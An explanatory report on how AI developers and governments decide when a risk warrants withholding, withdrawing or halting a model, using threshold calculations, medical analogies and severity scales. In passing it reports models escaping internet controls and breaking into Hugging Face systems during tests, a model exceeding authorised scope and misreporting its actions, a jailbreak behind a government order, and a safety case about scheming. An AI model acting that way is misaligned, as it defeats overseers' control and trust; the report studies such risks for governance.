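# How to decide which AI risks warrant decisive intervention: severity, evidence and response thresholds

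## What has to be decided, and by whom

Companies that build advanced AI models, and the governments that oversee them, sometimes have to decide whether to stop a model before anyone knows how dangerous it is. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faced such a decision on 7 August 2026 over Astra, a model still in development. Astra had done so well in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, as it explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

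At OpenAI, "critical" means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company had no proof yet that Astra could do this. Acting without proof meant delaying a valuable product, and some research, over a danger that might not exist, but waiting for it would have meant running a possibly dangerous model under security built for weaker ones.

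A decisive intervention is a step that stops or sharply restricts an AI system or its development, and that has significant downsides. It is hard to know when a risk is severe enough, and the evidence strong enough, to warrant one.

### The range of responses

The lightest response is closer monitoring, in which the developer lets the model run but watches it more carefully. OpenAI put automated monitors on every "agentic" use of Astra, meaning every use in which the model takes actions with software tools. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and can call in a security team to interrupt it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers.

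Added safeguards limit what a model can access or which requests it will carry out. For Astra, they included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy it. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreak" tests, which use prompts designed to get round safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

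A restricted release gives the model only to some people, or gives everyone a version with certain abilities blocked. OpenAI chose this approach for Astra on 1 September. The model would be generally available, but at first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had done something similar earlier in the year. It first showed its Mythos model to a select group, then released Fable, which has the same underlying capabilities but more guardrails, for general use (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

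Withholding means not releasing the model at all. OpenAI did this in late September with a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company said "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorised, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done. Some withheld models may never be released. Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release the strongest internal models, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026).

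Withdrawal takes away a model that people already use. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the recalled commercial model had reached hundreds of millions of people.

A halt to training intervenes earlier, while the capability is still being developed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, on the latest models it meant to deploy. That halt lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

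A government order comes last because it takes the choice away from the developer. It differs from the other responses on the list in that it can impose any of them. The June withdrawal resulted from such an order. A US export-control directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from accessing the two models. This included Anthropic's own foreign staff, and the company concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone.

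Withholding a system, withdrawing it or halting its training is a decisive intervention, and so is a government order to do any of these. Monitoring and added safeguards are not decisive, however much they cost, because the system keeps running. Restricted release may or may not be decisive, depending on how many users lose access. The limits on Astra's cybersecurity features were not, since most users still had a working model. The restriction on Mythos was still decisive after the US government let it back in late June for just over 100 American companies and federal agencies, because almost everyone else remained shut out.

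The order from light to heavy is only rough. OpenAI lost time and money during its two-week training pause, but no customer lost a service, so the pause affected users much less than the events of June did.

### What there is to weigh

Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened, including its scale and whether anyone could undo it. Likelihood is the probability that it happens. Risk assessors usually consider the two together. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes risk estimation as quantifying both for each path from a hazard to a harm.

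Strength of evidence is how well an estimate would hold up against new information, and it is easy to confuse with likelihood. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both put the chance of heads at one half. Ten more tosses could reasonably change the second person's estimate a lot but should barely change the first's. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" was a remark about evidence in this sense, and the company attached no probability to it or to the dangers of GPT-6.1 Astra. The complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli supported the decision to withhold that model, but pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

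A harm is more urgent the less time remains to prevent it. Urgency is separate from severity. A modest harm that can be prevented only today can be more urgent than a catastrophe ten years away, which may leave plenty of time for study.

Reversibility affects both how severe a harm is and how much damage a mistaken intervention does. A developer that withholds a model can still release it after a month's delay, but nobody can retrieve weights that thousands of strangers have already downloaded.

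These considerations can conflict, as two hypothetical cases with invented numbers show. In the first, a developer will publish a model's weights tomorrow. A single disputed test suggests that the model could help an amateur grow a dangerous pathogen, and the developer's experts put the chance of a resulting outbreak at 1 in 500. In the second, an AI customer-service agent already in use sends 3% of refunds to the wrong account. Logs confirm the errors, and the bank can recover the money. Likelihood and strength of evidence favor dealing with the refunds first, but severity, urgency and reversibility favor dealing with the pathogen risk first. Publication is permanent, whereas delaying it by a week would do little harm. A decision-maker who considered only proven harms would fix the refunds first and allow the weights to be published.

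### The two errors

A false alarm is acting when there was no danger. A missed danger is not acting when there was one.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026 several of its models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI missed the danger while monitoring the work it considered riskiest, which left out some of the runs in which models used tools.

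It is harder to say whether the US directive of June was a false alarm. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding and said the jailbreak behind the order had exposed a handful of minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Access returned after about two weeks, but this does not show that Anthropic was right, because the government and the company had spent that time working on the government's concerns, and Bove reports that Anthropic then promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

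False alarms are hard to identify afterwards because once someone has stopped a model, nobody can see what it would have done. Missed dangers tend to leave victims and logs, so a record of past decisions will contain more evidence of people acting too late than of people acting unnecessarily. Later testing can fill in part of the picture. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet its critical level, so the August suspicion about the model's abilities was correct, but it is still unknown whether anyone would have been harmed without the pause.

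With evidence of the same quality, a decision-maker who acts more readily will miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms. Better evidence can reduce both, but there may not be time to gather it when a risk is urgent. False alarms can also be dangerous. OpenAI warned Astra's users that its safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, and a defender whose tool stops working may leave a real flaw unfixed.

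### A rule or a judgement

A decision-maker can choose a response to a risk in advance or wait until a case arises. Choosing in advance means setting a trigger, an observable condition that sets off a stated response. In a small-scale example from OpenAI's monitoring, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that a highest-priority alert is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. Triggers are attractive because people choose them before a launch date or a rival's progress gives them reasons to ignore the risk, and because outsiders can later check whether the triggers were followed.

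Judging the case means looking at all the evidence once it has arrived and then choosing. This is attractive because decision-makers can consider facts that nobody foresaw when writing the rule.

Real decisions often mix the two. OpenAI defined a critical cyber capability before it tested Astra, but concluding that the model might meet that definition required expert assessment as well as the test results.

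### Who decides

Developers make most of these decisions. OpenAI itself made every decision about Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra. It told the US administration about the August delay "voluntarily", a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Scientists who welcomed the September decision were uneasy about this arrangement. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford told the Science Media Centre that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process, and Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable boundaries. As a concession, Anthropic and OpenAI both intend to let independent evaluators work inside the company, White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. The evaluators would assess safeguards and training, which would not give them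 a veto.

Governments differ in what they can do. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had formal powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The United States acted in June through export controls, which are a tool for keeping technology from foreigners. In August its administration was still working on a process for reviewing models before release, and Axios found that companies briefed on the plan did not yet know who would review the models, how long it would take or what would count as a sufficient national risk. Anthropic favours letting government block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts", and complained that the June directive did not follow such a process.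 Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models but depends on developers to provide them, and Anthropic decided not to submit Mythos 5.1.

International bodies work by persuasion and agreement, and there is little agreement. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the call, but a spokesman for China's foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering".

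### How thresholds became the common language

Most of these actors now discuss the decision in terms of thresholds of computation, capability or risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports on expert discussions that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, convened at the 2025 AI summit in Paris. It describes thresholds as points fixed in advance above which further precautions become necessary. It also says that setting a threshold means deciding how safe is safe enough, which is a value judgement that a precise-looking probability can hide.

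The idea entered company policy in 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December. Both are safety frameworks, meaning published policies on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. OpenAI's framework has a "High" level of cyber capability below its "Critical" level, and no model before Astra had gone beyond High.

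In 2024 the practice spread to much of the industry. On 21 May, as a summit opened in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had secured. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Companies without a safety framework promised to publish one. Each framework would explain at what threshold a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it, and how the company would stay below that threshold. If it could not, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories were to take advice on their thresholds from trusted outsiders, including home governments where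 appropriate, and to publish the thresholds before the Paris summit.

Governments made a looser promise. At the end of the summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as AI helping people build biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

In the Seoul commitments, companies in rival countries adopted the same wording for a refusal to build, but each company chose its own threshold and the commitments were voluntary. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, said at the time that regulation would have to accompany them. Companies can also drop voluntary commitments. Anthropic had pledged to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but Axios reports that it rolled back the pledge in February 2026.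 It argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. That is a serious argument against pausing alone, but every developer can make it, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause.

Legislators have since turned part of this into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). In the European Union, a code of practice under the AI Act calls on providers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods to estimate and model "systemic" risks, those that could affect society at large. Jackson and colleagues note that the code does not define these methods and that experts do not agree on what they are. The response is also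 unsettled, since the experts in Paris left open what anyone should do once a model has crossed a threshold.

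## How sure one must be before acting

How sure a decision-maker must be depends on how burdensome acting would be and how much harm it would prevent. A light precaution against a huge loss can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely, but an almost certain danger may not justify a burdensome precaution that prevents little harm. The action threshold is the probability of danger above which acting is better than not acting, and it can be found with a short calculation.

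### Deriving the threshold

Suppose that acting causes a loss of C, whether or not the danger is real. If the danger is real and nobody acts, the loss is L. Acting averts a share e of L, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it). The danger is real with probability p.

Without action, the expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is pL. With action, it is C plus the part of the loss that happens anyway, p(1 − e)L. Acting is better when

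C + p(1 − e)L < pL

Taking p(1 − e)L from both sides leaves C < peL. Dividing by eL then gives the rule, which is to act when

p > C/(eL)

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that might enable a very destructive cyberattack. Delaying the release would cost $2 billion, and the attack would cost $100 billion. If the delay would avert the whole loss, it is justified when the probability of the attack is above 2/100, or 2%. If it would avert half the loss, the threshold is 4%. If rivals will release similar models anyway, so that the delay would avert only a tenth of the loss, the threshold is 20%. All three thresholds are well below 50%, so the developer should sometimes delay even when the model probably would not lead to an attack.

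The share averted makes a tenfold difference here, and it depends heavily on what other developers do. If the delay averted less than 2% of the loss, the threshold would exceed 100%, and even certainty would not justify a delay by this developer alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race to build artificial general intelligence, similarly finds that if a catastrophe would hurt all the competitors equally, its harm cancels out of the calculation that determines when each of them deploys. Now suppose the developer and its four rivals all delay, at 2 billion dollars each. The cost rises to 10 billion, but the delay averts the whole loss, so the threshold falls from 20% for one developer alone to 10%.

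The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. A developer that counted the full cost of delay but only the 5 billion dollars of damage it would suffer itself would set the threshold at 40%, even if delay prevented all the damage. The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) find in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that private firms can adopt a risky technology too quickly because they count only their own losses.

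Finally, a delay averts more if people use the time well. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a developer whose AI is speeding up its own AI research. Some danger builds up each month a given AI runs, and some comes with each step to a stronger one. A pause puts off the next step, but the current AI stays dangerous, and the next step will be just as dangerous later unless safety research has made progress. Gan takes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the developer does only safety research at first, then resumes development and keeps putting its spare computing power into safety, the chance falls to 8%. That corresponds to an e of about 0.9, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The result holds only if safety research is productive enough, and as Gan says, nobody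 has measured how much risk a month of it removes.

### Treating before the results arrive

Doctors have used this kind of reasoning for decades, because they often have to choose a treatment before they know whether the patient has the disease. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, with lung cancer, which they want to be nearly certain of before starting chemotherapy.

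Medical versions of the formula usually separate the harm H of treating a patient without the disease from the net benefit B of treating one who has it. Treating is better when pB > (1 − p)H, which gives a threshold of H/(H + B). Acting on a false alarm loses C, and acting on a real danger gains eL − C. Substituting these for H and B gives the same threshold as before, C/(eL).

Pauker and Kassirer described the basic threshold in 1975. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added the option of testing first, which splits the threshold in two. Below the "testing" threshold, the disease is so unlikely that the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, it is so likely that the doctor should treat at once. Between them, the doctor should test and let the result decide. Both thresholds depend on how reliable and how risky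 the test is, as well as on the treatment.

Testing before treatment causes delay, and with suspected bacterial meningitis that delay can be fatal. Doctors confirm the disease with a lumbar puncture, which takes fluid from around the spinal cord. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2025) recommends intravenous antibiotics as soon as doctors in a hospital suspect the disease, and calls the first hour the "golden" period for starting them. It says doctors should do the lumbar puncture first if possible, but should not delay treatment for it.

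Most adults with suspected meningitis turn out not to have the bacterial form. McGill, Griffiths and colleagues (2018), in *Incidence, aetiology, and sequelae of viral meningitis in UK adults*, followed 1,126 adults with suspected meningitis at 42 English hospitals. Tests proved a bacterial cause in 99, about 9%. The true share may be somewhat higher, since another 267 had meningitis of unknown cause. Unneeded antibiotics usually mean a few days of treatment and perhaps a longer stay in hospital.

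Waiting for the result can do much more damage. Eisen, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *Longer than 2 hours to antibiotics is associated with doubling of mortality*, pooled the records of 659 adults with bacterial meningitis, of whom 22% died. After adjustment for other differences between patients, the odds of death were 2.29 times as high for those who got antibiotics more than two hours after reaching hospital. The study was observational, so patients treated late may have differed in ways the records did not capture. The WHO rates the certainty of the evidence for prompt treatment as "very low", but still makes a strong recommendation for it because it is confident that the benefits outweigh the harms.

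Doctors need to be surer before treating early when early treatment helps less or has greater drawbacks. NICE's *Rationale and impact*, which explains the reasoning behind England's meningitis guideline, notes that antibiotics can spoil the results of a lumbar puncture. For some patients, it may be safe to delay antibiotics slightly longer than an hour so that doctors can do the puncture first. NICE also found no clear benefit from giving antibiotics for suspected bacterial meningitis before the patient reaches hospital, so it reserves pre-hospital antibiotics for patients in whom doctors strongly suspect the disease and whose journey will take too long.

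Doctors treat suspected meningitis before tests confirm it, which is a good argument against waiting for proof but a weaker one for any particular AI intervention. Antibiotics are cheap, doctors know that they work, and thousands of earlier cases show how often a suspicion is correct. Halting a model can cost billions and may achieve little if rivals carry on, and there is no comparable set of earlier cases to learn from. The AI decision is easier in one respect, because a developer can keep testing a model it holds back, whereas antibiotics interfere with the test for meningitis.

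### What an alarm is worth

A test result changes the probability of danger, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of new models are dangerous. A test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 safe models. That makes 585 alarms, of which 90 are correct, or about 15%. As a formula:

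(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

A test that seems accurate is therefore wrong in about 85% of its alarms, because safe models are so much more common than dangerous ones. An alarm still justifies delay if delay averts the whole loss, because the chance that a flagged model is dangerous, about 15%, is far above the 2% threshold for action. Delaying all 585 flagged models would cost 1,170 billion dollars, most of it wasted on safe models, and would avert losses of 9,000 billion.

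The same alarm would not justify a delay that averts only a tenth of the loss, because the threshold for that delay is 20%. The decision also depends on the assumption that 1% of models are dangerous. If only 1 model in 1,000 were dangerous, an alarm would raise the probability to just 1.8%, slightly below the lowest of the three thresholds.

These numbers also give Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds for the AI example. In the table, the test is assumed to cost nothing and give an immediate result.

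| Share of loss that delay averts | Action threshold without a test | Release without testing below | Delay without testing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2% | 0.1% | 16% |
| Half | 4% | 0.2% | 28% |
| A tenth | 20% | 1.4% | 70% |

A model with a 1% chance of being dangerous falls in the testing range in the first two rows. In the last row it falls below the range, so the developer should release it without testing, because no test result would change that decision.

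### Waiting to learn

One can calculate the value of a test. If delay would avert the whole loss and the chance of danger is 1%, releasing the model untested has an expected loss of $1 billion, less than the $2 billion cost of a delay. Testing first and delaying only after an alarm lowers the expected loss to $217 million, of which $117 million comes from delays and $100 million from dangers the test misses. The test is worth running if its total cost, including the cost of holding the model back until the result arrives, is less than the $783 million reduction in expected loss.

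Economists who study investment make a more general version of this point. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how companies adopt AI, summarizes their view that a firm considering an irreversible investment with uncertain returns should generally want more than a positive expected profit, because being able to wait is valuable. If the firm commits now, it gives up the chance to decide later with better information. A release that looks worthwhile on average may therefore still be premature, especially if the developer would publish the model's weights.

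Acemoglu and Lensman apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, society can adopt a powerful technology in many sectors without knowing whether it will prove disastrous. If a disaster comes, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. Every month without a disaster is a reason to be more optimistic, so it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If a disaster would do great damage, a technology that improves faster should generally spread more slowly, because its capacity for harm grows along with its usefulness and a short delay sacrifices little compared with the long-run benefits.

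Acemoglu and Lensman assume, mostly for simplicity, that society learns about the danger equally fast however few sectors use the technology. If people discover harms mainly by using a system, they would learn much less during a complete halt. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, the economist Joshua Gans prefers small-scale experiments to a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit them. Whether experiments or a pause is better depends on the danger. A small trial can reveal that a model gives bad medical advice, but it is much less suitable for finding out whether a model will escape its developer's control, since a single failure might be catastrophic.

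Irreversibility can also be a reason to intervene quickly. If a model is already in use and the harm is becoming permanent, gathering more evidence leaves less time in which withdrawing the model would help. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds the same trade-off in climate policy. Waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while early action is better when they learn slowly and a tipping point may come soon. The need for more evidence is therefore a much better reason to wait when a developer is holding a model back than when millions of people are using it.

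Interventions can be irreversible too. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) found irreversibility on both sides of climate policy, since greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere and nobody can recover money spent on clean technology that proves unnecessary. For AI, the equivalent would be the leading country losing its lead. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that if that country halted its most advanced work, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. On that estimate, a pause of a few weeks is easy to undo, but a pause of two years might not be.

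### When nobody knows the probability

The weakest point of the method is p. The 9% in the meningitis study came from counting patients. Nobody can count catastrophic AI models in the same way, and the 1% in the example was made up. Even in medicine, where there are patients to count, *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on the best way to set the threshold, and notes that it shifts with how ill the patient is and how much weight each doctor gives to the risks.

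However, a decision-maker only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. Suppose the threshold is 2% and experts' estimates range from 5% to 40%. The experts disagree a great deal, but all of their estimates support acting. If the estimates range from 0.5% to 10%, the disagreement affects the decision, and the money is best spent on a test. That whole range lies between the 0.1% and 16% in the first row of the table.

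One can also infer from a decision how likely the decision-maker thought the danger was. If OpenAI was weighing the downsides of pausing against expected losses when it paused work on Astra, it must have put the probability of harm above its threshold for pausing. If it had stated that threshold, outsiders could have disputed it.

An analyst who leaves out small, imprecise probabilities is treating them as exactly zero, which Weitzman objected to. Similarly, regulators who postpone a decision are in effect accepting the risk while they wait. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) criticises regulators for waiting until they have enough evidence without saying how much would be enough.

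### Losses that swamp the sum

A very large L causes a different problem. If the feared loss in the example were 100 trillion dollars instead of 100 billion, the threshold would drop from 2% to 1 in 50,000, and almost any story about a danger would justify a delay. Human extinction is an even more extreme case. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a planner acting in society's interest would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove an extinction risk that seems almost negligible, particularly if the planner gives the distant future great weight.

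Weitzman argued that people who are unsure how widely outcomes can vary should expect a "fat tail", meaning that extreme outcomes are rare but much less rare than under an ordinary bell curve. This is because past experience contains so little information about events far outside it. Worse disasters are less likely, but the damage to welfare grows faster than the probability falls. There is then no upper limit on how much people should sacrifice now to be slightly better off in the future. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem".

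An analyst can get a finite answer by capping the loss, but the answer then depends on the cap. In one of Weitzman's examples, a society that values its survival at 1,000 times its consumption should be willing to give up about 83% of its consumption to avoid a catastrophe with a probability of 0.5%. If it values its survival at only 100 times its consumption, the same formula gives 33%. Nobody knows whether either value is close to right.

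The theorem does not apply to every frightening possibility. Nordhaus, another climate economist, points out that it holds only with strong risk aversion as well as fat tails. Weitzman wanted people to judge case by case how far it matters, and thought it mattered less where existing knowledge limits the probability or the damage. For example, astronomers know enough about orbits and past collisions to say that large asteroid strikes are extremely rare. Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of possible catastrophes, though in 2009 he thought climate change more worrying. Many AI harms have an obvious ceiling. A faulty refund agent cannot lose more money than it has access to, so the ordinary calculation works well for it. The calculation is least reliable for engineered pandemics and loss of control over AI, where nobody can say with confidence how bad the worst case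 would be.

### Precaution and its critics

The precautionary principle gives a different answer to how sure one must be, and it has a weak and a strong form. The legal scholar Sunstein (2003) quotes both in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. Under the weak form, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage". The strong form is in the Wingspread Declaration, which a group including scientists, officials and environmental activists issued in 1998. It applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

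*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the precautionary principle in international law could, in theory, require regulation of AI even though scientists disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's existence at all. Opponents of regulation treat that disagreement as a reason to wait.

The Rio wording allows an action threshold as long as it is below 100%, and the term "cost-effective" allows for weighing a measure's costs. Sunstein mainly criticizes the strong form of the principle. He argues that it gives no guidance because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk and is therefore forbidden. For example, withholding a hacking tool from attackers also withholds it from defenders. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to give an answer only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They mind losses more than missed gains, worry about dangers that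 come easily to mind, and tend to neglect how likely a bad outcome is and what else a regulation will do.

Defenders of precaution can reply that someone always bears the burden of proof. A rule that lets a developer release a model until somebody proves it dangerous puts that burden on the public, which usually knows less about the model. On this view, the strong principle is a default for when evidence is missing, and the developer can overcome it by producing some. This is a reasonable way to allocate the work of testing, but it still requires a threshold for how much evidence is enough.

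Another reply is to reserve precaution for the worst cases. Sunstein later proposed this himself, according to America Magazine's review of his book *Laws of Fear*. He recommended an "anti-catastrophe principle" for potentially catastrophic harms, with cost-benefit analysis as a check on exaggerated fears. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* proposes looking at how a harm spreads. If it is likely to spread swiftly and exponentially through a whole system, as an epidemic does, cost-benefit analysis can itself favour precaution, because under the formula each delay after the harm starts reduces the share of the loss that acting can still avert. A decision-maker who waits for more certainty may therefore find that the threshold has risen too.

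Sunstein's point about risks on every side can also go into the calculation. Suppose that acting has its own probability d of causing an equally large loss, perhaps because it hands the lead to a more reckless developer. Acting is then better only when peL > C + dL, so the threshold becomes

p > C/(eL) + d/e

As L grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second does not change. An enormous possible loss therefore no longer justifies acting on every faint suspicion. If a delay would avert half of the loss but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one just as bad, the probability of danger must exceed 0.2% for the delay to be worthwhile, no matter how large the loss is.

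## Grading severity and urgency

In the calculations so far, the loss L has been a sum of money. Real harms also include deaths, stolen records and rigged elections, and few decision-makers try to put a price on each. They usually sort harms into levels instead.

### A five-level scale

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rate AI risks on a five-level scale, with each level defined for ten kinds of harm. The table covers three of these kinds of harm.

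| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
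| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

The other seven are damage to infrastructure, property and the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, and violations of human rights and of privacy.

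The upper levels are very wide. "Severe" runs from about 100 deaths to 1 million, so two severe harms can differ 10,000-fold. If acting costs the same in both cases, the probability at which it becomes worthwhile can differ by as much. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, still favour rough bands, because new or very rare events leave little data for anything more exact. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests narrower steps, starting with 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100, and separate scales for particular sectors or types of harm. Narrow steps suit harms that people can count, but even the order of magnitude of deaths from an engineered pandemic is a guess.

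The scale also has no level for a loss of $50 billion, because the researchers raised the minimum for "catastrophic" from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot and left "severe" unchanged. Some harms at the same level look badly matched, such as election interference and a loss of $10,000, which are both "minor". Saeri and colleagues accept that harms at the same level may not be equally severe, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

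### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a single threshold rather than graded levels of severity. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition mainly determines which risks a large developer must assess and manage under its safety framework, and it does not oblige anyone to stop a model.

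The word "catastrophic" conveys very little without a number. On the five-level scale, 51 deaths would be only "substantial", two levels below "catastrophic", but other papers set the threshold for "catastrophic" far higher. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the word when a risk affects roughly a tenth of the world's population.

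The main argument for fixed figures is that, without them, a developer and its reviewers can agree that a model will not cause severe harm and mean quite different things. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, to show that a model was incapable of scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the outside reviewers could find no definition of "severe harm" and had to write one. After consulting New York's RAISE Act and British government guidance, they defined it as more than $1 billion of economic impact, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Like a trigger, a figure fixed in advance is also harder to weaken later.

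However, a precise figure can look more scientific than it is. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee's later analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists exemptions added to meet opponents' concerns, including one for losses in share value. A cyberattack that did $200 million of damage and cut a company's market value by $5 billion would therefore fall below the threshold.

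The words "single incident" also exclude harm spread across many separate incidents. Suppose an AI agent acting on its own steals $2,000 from each of a million people over a year. The total is $2 billion, but if each theft counts as a separate incident, none comes near the threshold. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes an earlier draft that might have covered these thefts, because it applied to "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct".

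Setting thresholds in both deaths and money also implies an exchange rate between them. SB 53 treats $1 billion of damage the same as 50 people killed or seriously injured, which is $20 million a person. The boundary of "catastrophic" on the five-level scale implies $100,000 a death. Nobody proposed either number as the value of a life, but anyone who treats the human and financial harms at a threshold as equally bad is using such a value.

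Finally, a count of deaths depends on what would have happened otherwise. One expert whom Saeri and colleagues consulted gave the example of formulas that estimate kidney function. Some overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting. The expert asked whether to count all those deaths as harm from the formula, or only those that the likely alternative would have prevented. The two counts could differ greatly if the alternative is an expensive blood test that many of these patients' insurance would not cover.

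### What 272 experts expected

Saeri and colleagues used their scale in a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries, mostly in Europe and North America. Nearly half worked at universities, and nine worked for frontier AI companies. Each had at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

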